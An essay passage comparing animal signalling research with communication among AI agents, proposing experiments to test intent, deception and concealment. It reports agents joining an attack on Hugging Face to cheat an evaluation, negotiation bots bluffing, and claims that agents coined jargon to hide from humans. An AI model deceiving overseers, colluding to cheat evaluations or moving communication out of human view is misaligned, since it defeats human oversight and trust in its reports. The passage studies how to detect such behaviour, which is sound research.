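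Wheeler and Fischer (2012), in *Functionally referential signals*, accept the concept of information but argue that functional reference directs attention to the wrong calls. A listener can easily interpret a call that occurs in only one situation. If a call occurs in several situations, the listener has to combine it with other clues, which probably takes more sophisticated thinking. They also argue that callers are inflexible. Infant vervets give eagle calls to falling leaves but not to leopards, which suggests that they are learning what counts as a flying threat, not which call to use for it. Wheeler and Fischer recommend abandoning the term "functional reference".

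Scarantino and Clay would rather revise the standard definition so that context can help determine what a call refers to. Guinea fowl, for example, give the same alarm call to leopards and sometimes to human poachers. Diana monkeys that hear it usually act as if a leopard were present, but if something has already alerted them to humans, they act as if humans were present. In the emergent code from Kottur and colleagues' game, "1" meant blue after one question and triangle after another, so it fails the standard definition but would pass the revised one.

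Showing that a signal meets the revised definition still doesn't show whether it was sent with intent. *A case for animal reference* argues that both versions of functional reference, and Wheeler and Fischer's alternative, overlook at least some of the psychology of producing a signal. Rendall (2021), in *Aping Language*, compares the vervets' calls with a baby's crying. Parents can often infer that their baby is hungry from the cry, the time since the last feed and what they know of the baby. But the cry expresses distress, and nobody would call it a word for hunger.

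### What callers take into account

If a monkey calls to inform others, it should call more when they don't know about the danger. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, found little sign of this. Vervets keep calling long after the whole group has seen the predator and reached safety. In experiments, captive macaque mothers didn't change their alarm calling based on whether their offspring already knew about a danger. Adult vervets never correct infants that give eagle calls to pigeons.

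Many animals call less when they are alone. Cheney and Seyfarth point out that this only requires the caller to notice who is there, not what those listeners know.

They also studied the loud barks that baboons give when moving through woodland. The barks come in clusters, as if the baboons were answering one another, and 92% of the barks by 23 females came within five minutes of an earlier one. If females had answered barks at random, 96% of these replies would have followed another female's bark and 4% would have followed the caller's own. In fact, 74% followed another female's bark and 66% followed the caller's own, with some following both. The clusters therefore arose mainly because each female tended to bark several times in a row. When the researchers played a female the bark of a close relative, she barked back in only 19% of trials, mostly when she was near the back of the group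 or had no other female nearby. The apparent replies were largely barks by females who were each lost or nearly lost.

The same analysis would work on a log of AI agents' messages. Two agents that post status reports in bursts can seem to be replying to each other even if neither reads the other's posts.

One can write the sensitivity that Cheney and Seyfarth were looking for as

$$\Delta = p(m \mid o, \text{receiver uninformed}) - p(m \mid o, \text{receiver informed}),$$

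where $m$ is the warning and $o$ is what the sender can see of the danger, which the experimenter keeps the same. It is the sender's counterpart to positive listening. If the sender ignores what the receiver knows, $\Delta$ is 0. But a positive $\Delta$ doesn't settle the matter, because a sender can only find out what the receiver knows from some clue, such as where it was looking. It may have learned to respond to the clue without representing the receiver's knowledge at all.

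### Marks of intent and simpler rules

The evidence from apes is stronger. Wheeler and Fischer describe a study by Crockford and colleagues in which wild chimpanzees that found a snake were more likely to give an alarm call if other group members were unlikely to know about it. They consider this suggestive, but point out that informing others on purpose requires understanding that others have knowledge and beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether chimpanzees understand this. A chimpanzee might follow a simpler rule, such as calling whenever a companion arrives who wasn't there when the snake appeared.

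Primate researchers who argue for intentional signalling usually look for several kinds of evidence together. The animal's signalling should depend on whether an audience is present, paying attention and already informed. The animal should persist if the signal fails and stop once it has achieved its goal.

All of these can become experiments on AI agents. Suppose a sender finds corrupted records in a shared database that a receiver is about to use.

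| Mark | Experiment | Simpler rule that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Audience present | Compare warnings when the receiver is online and offline | Send if the channel lists another agent |
| Audience attentive | Keep the receiver online, but show the sender that it isn't reading messages | Send only after a "ready" signal |
| Audience uninformed | Let the sender see the receiver open either the error report or an unrelated file | Don't mention what is in a file the receiver has opened |
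| Persistence | Prevent the first warning from arriving | Resend until there is a reply |
| Stopping | Let the receiver switch to a clean copy and say so | Stop after any reply |

Much of the internet relies on a simple rule for persistence. A computer sending a file resends any piece that the receiving computer doesn't acknowledge, and we can explain this behavior without assuming that the sender wants to be understood.

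The experimenter can then look for cases where the simple rule and the supposed goal predict different behaviour. Suppose the receiver replies "thanks" but keeps using the corrupted records. A sender that resends until it gets a reply will stop, while one that is trying to protect the receiver's work should try again, perhaps in different words. If the receiver instead switches to a clean copy without replying, the first sender will keep sending and the second should stop, provided it can see the switch. To test whether the sender responds to what the receiver knows, the experimenter could have the receiver open the error report before the latest fault appears in it. A sender that tracks what the receiver knows should still warn it about that fault, while one that only tracks which files the receiver has opened will not.

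No finite set of tests can exclude every simple rule, but each new case makes the rule needed to explain the results more complicated. The tests should therefore use cases that training is unlikely to have covered. Such cases are hard to find for language models, because their training data contains many examples of people repeating themselves, checking that others have understood and leaving out what everyone knows. Their messages also vary for trivial reasons, so each condition needs many runs.

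A sender that passes all these tests shows only that it works towards an effect on the receiver. Grice also required the sender to intend that the receiver recognise its intention to produce that effect. An experimenter could investigate this by letting the sender either warn the receiver openly or secretly redirect it to the clean copy, and varying whether the receiver would accept the redirection if it knew who was responsible. A sender that considers how the receiver will interpret its actions should respond to this difference.

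### Deception without intent

Biologists also describe some signals as deceptive without supposing that the sender planned anything. Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, discusses predatory fireflies that imitate the flashes of females of other species and so lure the males to their deaths. We can call the flash deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It makes the receiver respond as if something were the case that isn't.
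2. The sender benefits from this response.
3. Senders keep producing the signal because of that benefit, through evolution, learning or training.

Skyrms's definition is similar, but also requires the deception to be at the receiver's expense.

Receivers may keep responding to false signals because ignoring a true one would be much worse. Scarantino and Clay mention fork-tailed drongos, birds that use false alarms to scare meerkats away from food and then steal it. Suppose a meerkat loses a meal worth 1 point when it flees, but loses 20 points when it ignores a real predator. If a share $h$ of alarms is real, a meerkat that ignores an alarm loses $20h$ points on average, so fleeing is better whenever $h$ is more than 5%, even if nearly 95% of alarms are false.

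An experimenter can test all three conditions in trained agents. The first test compares the receiver's response to the message with its response when it sees the true state, and the second reads the sender's benefit from its reward. For the third, the experimenter can retrain the agents from scratch with a sender reward that doesn't depend on the receiver's response. If the misleading messages develop just as often, the benefit can't be what produces them, and they may be a by-product, like the announcements by Lowe and colleagues' agents.

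One objection is that the first condition needs an account of what a signal means, and on several accounts the firefly's flash isn't false. If a signal means whatever its function is to indicate, the predator's flash doesn't mean that a female is present, because its function is to mislead. On Millikan's account, meaning depends on cooperation between sender and receiver, and predator and prey don't cooperate. Stegmann therefore proposes that the receiver's history determines what a signal means. Males approach the flash because, in the past, flashes like it came from females of their own species, so to them it means that such a female is present, whoever produces it. This account correctly classifies the predator's flash as false, but it also implies that one signal can mean different things to different receivers.

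The definition is also broad enough to cover both a lie that an agent plans and a reflex that training happened to reward, which call for different precautions. If an overseer blocks the misleading message, the reflex may stop working, whereas an agent with a plan may look for another way to mislead.

The definition is also too narrow, which seems to me the more serious problem for language-model agents. Suppose an agent realises halfway through a task that a false report would help it, writes one and gets caught. The agent has never benefited from such a report, so no benefit has sustained the behaviour, and the third condition rules it out as deception. Most people would call it a lie, and it is the kind an overseer should worry about most.

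### The negotiating bots of 2017

In Facebook's 2017 experiment, bots negotiated in English over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each kind of item was worth a different number of points to each bot, and neither bot was given the other's values. When both bots learned from the points they won, some of their exchanges turned into repeated phrases, such as "to me" many times in a row. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the messages in English. Several news outlets wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down because they had invented their own language.

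The researchers observed the bots drifting away from normal English. The reports implied that the result was a language, and often that it was a secret one. Whether it was a language can be tested. For instance, if the number of repetitions showed how many items a bot wanted, changing that number should have changed the other bot's offer. But even a working code would not have been evidence that the bots were hiding anything from people, because their inputs were only their own point values and the conversation so far, with nothing about human readers.

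The bots also sometimes acted as if they wanted an item that was worth nothing to them, then later gave it up as if making a concession. This would meet the intent-free definition of deception if it misled the other bot and persisted because it won points. However, the bots had first learned to imitate human negotiators, who also bluff, so the behavior may have come from imitation. If bluffing became more common once the bots were training for points, that would suggest that the reward had encouraged it.

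### The "secret language" of 2026

The headlines in September 2026 were about simulated towns run by Emergence, where agents coined expressions that researchers often couldn't follow. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) calls the language secret. The headline on Fernández de Lis's report goes further and gives the agents a purpose, to "shut humans out".

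People often couldn't follow the expressions, but that doesn't show what the expressions were for. According to Baronchelli, nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. His more ordinary explanation is that agents that interact repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate can save effort by using shared expressions. People do the same with jargon at work, and outsiders who can't follow it usually have no reason to feel deceived.

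The SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) also argues that most of the conclusions people drew from the experiment were wrong. But it endorses a remark by Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, that being able to observe agents isn't the same as being able to understand them. That is a good reason for concern whether or not the agents intend to hide anything.

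Several of the terms researchers decoded, such as "name-first" and "cold read", are about accountability, so they don't look much like tools for concealment. This is weak evidence, though, because researchers would be less likely to decode terms that agents wanted to hide.

To test directly for hiding, an experimenter could tell some groups of agents that people were reading their messages and tell others that only agents were, then give some groups in each condition an activity that an overseer would stop. If agents were using obscure language to hide, their messages should become harder to read mainly when they had something to hide and believed that people were reading. If they were only saving effort, their messages should become harder to read as they gained shared experience, whoever they believed was reading. A simple rule could still produce the first pattern, since a model might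 have learned from fiction that characters under surveillance speak in code. But that pattern would be much better evidence of hiding than a count of messages that people couldn't understand.

The subheading of Fernández de Lis's report also mentions "episodes of deliberate deception". This claim needs its own evidence, because an agent can lie or tell the truth in either clear English or jargon.

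### Plans and evidence from inside the model

Avoiding all talk of intent can also be a mistake. According to Baronchelli, the agents that used a message board to organise the attack on Hugging Face hoped to cheat on an evaluation. Investigators found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and ethically wrong but joined in because helping the group seemed useful. An account that listed only which messages tended to precede which actions would leave out the goal that connected them, and would be worse at predicting what the agents would do if somebody blocked one route to it.

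Some of the agents began to sign their messages cryptographically after others impersonated them. This looks like sensitivity to an audience, since a signature only helps if receivers care who sent a message and can verify it. But the agents may have copied the practice from earlier posts, as they copied pieces of usernames on the wiki. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could put an agent on a board where nobody signs anything, introduce an impersonator and see whether the agent invents a way to prove its identity.

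With AI agents, researchers can also examine the sender's internal activity, rerun the sender from the same point and change one part of that activity. In the database example, they could first train a probe to predict from this activity whether the receiver knows about the fault. The probe should also work on scenarios with different wording, or it may only have learned to detect a phrase such as "opened the report".

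To test whether the sender uses this information, the researchers would change the activity to what it normally looks like when the receiver already knows, leave the rest alone, and see whether the warning disappears. A random change of the same size should have less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a planned "rabbit" into a "mouse", which shows that this kind of intervention can work on a plan to use a particular word. Changing what a model represents about another agent's knowledge may be harder.

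The same approach could help distinguish a mistake from a lie. Suppose the sender falsely reports that the database is fine. If its internal activity also represents the database as fine, it has probably made a mistake. If its activity represents the fault, and the false report depends on the sender expecting the receiver to believe it, the evidence of a plan to deceive is much stronger. Researchers could test that dependence by changing the expectation so that the sender predicts disbelief, then checking whether it still gives the false report. This would work even for a lie the agent had never told before, which the intent-free definition misses.

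A negative result would be less informative, because the model might represent the plan in a form that the probe can't detect, just as Denamganaï's English descriptions never mentioned a hint that a simple probe could find. A positive result might not satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who also require beliefs about what expressions mean. But an overseer who found that a false report depended on the sender's expectation of being believed would have good reason to distrust that agent's other reports, whether or not the expectation counted as an intention.
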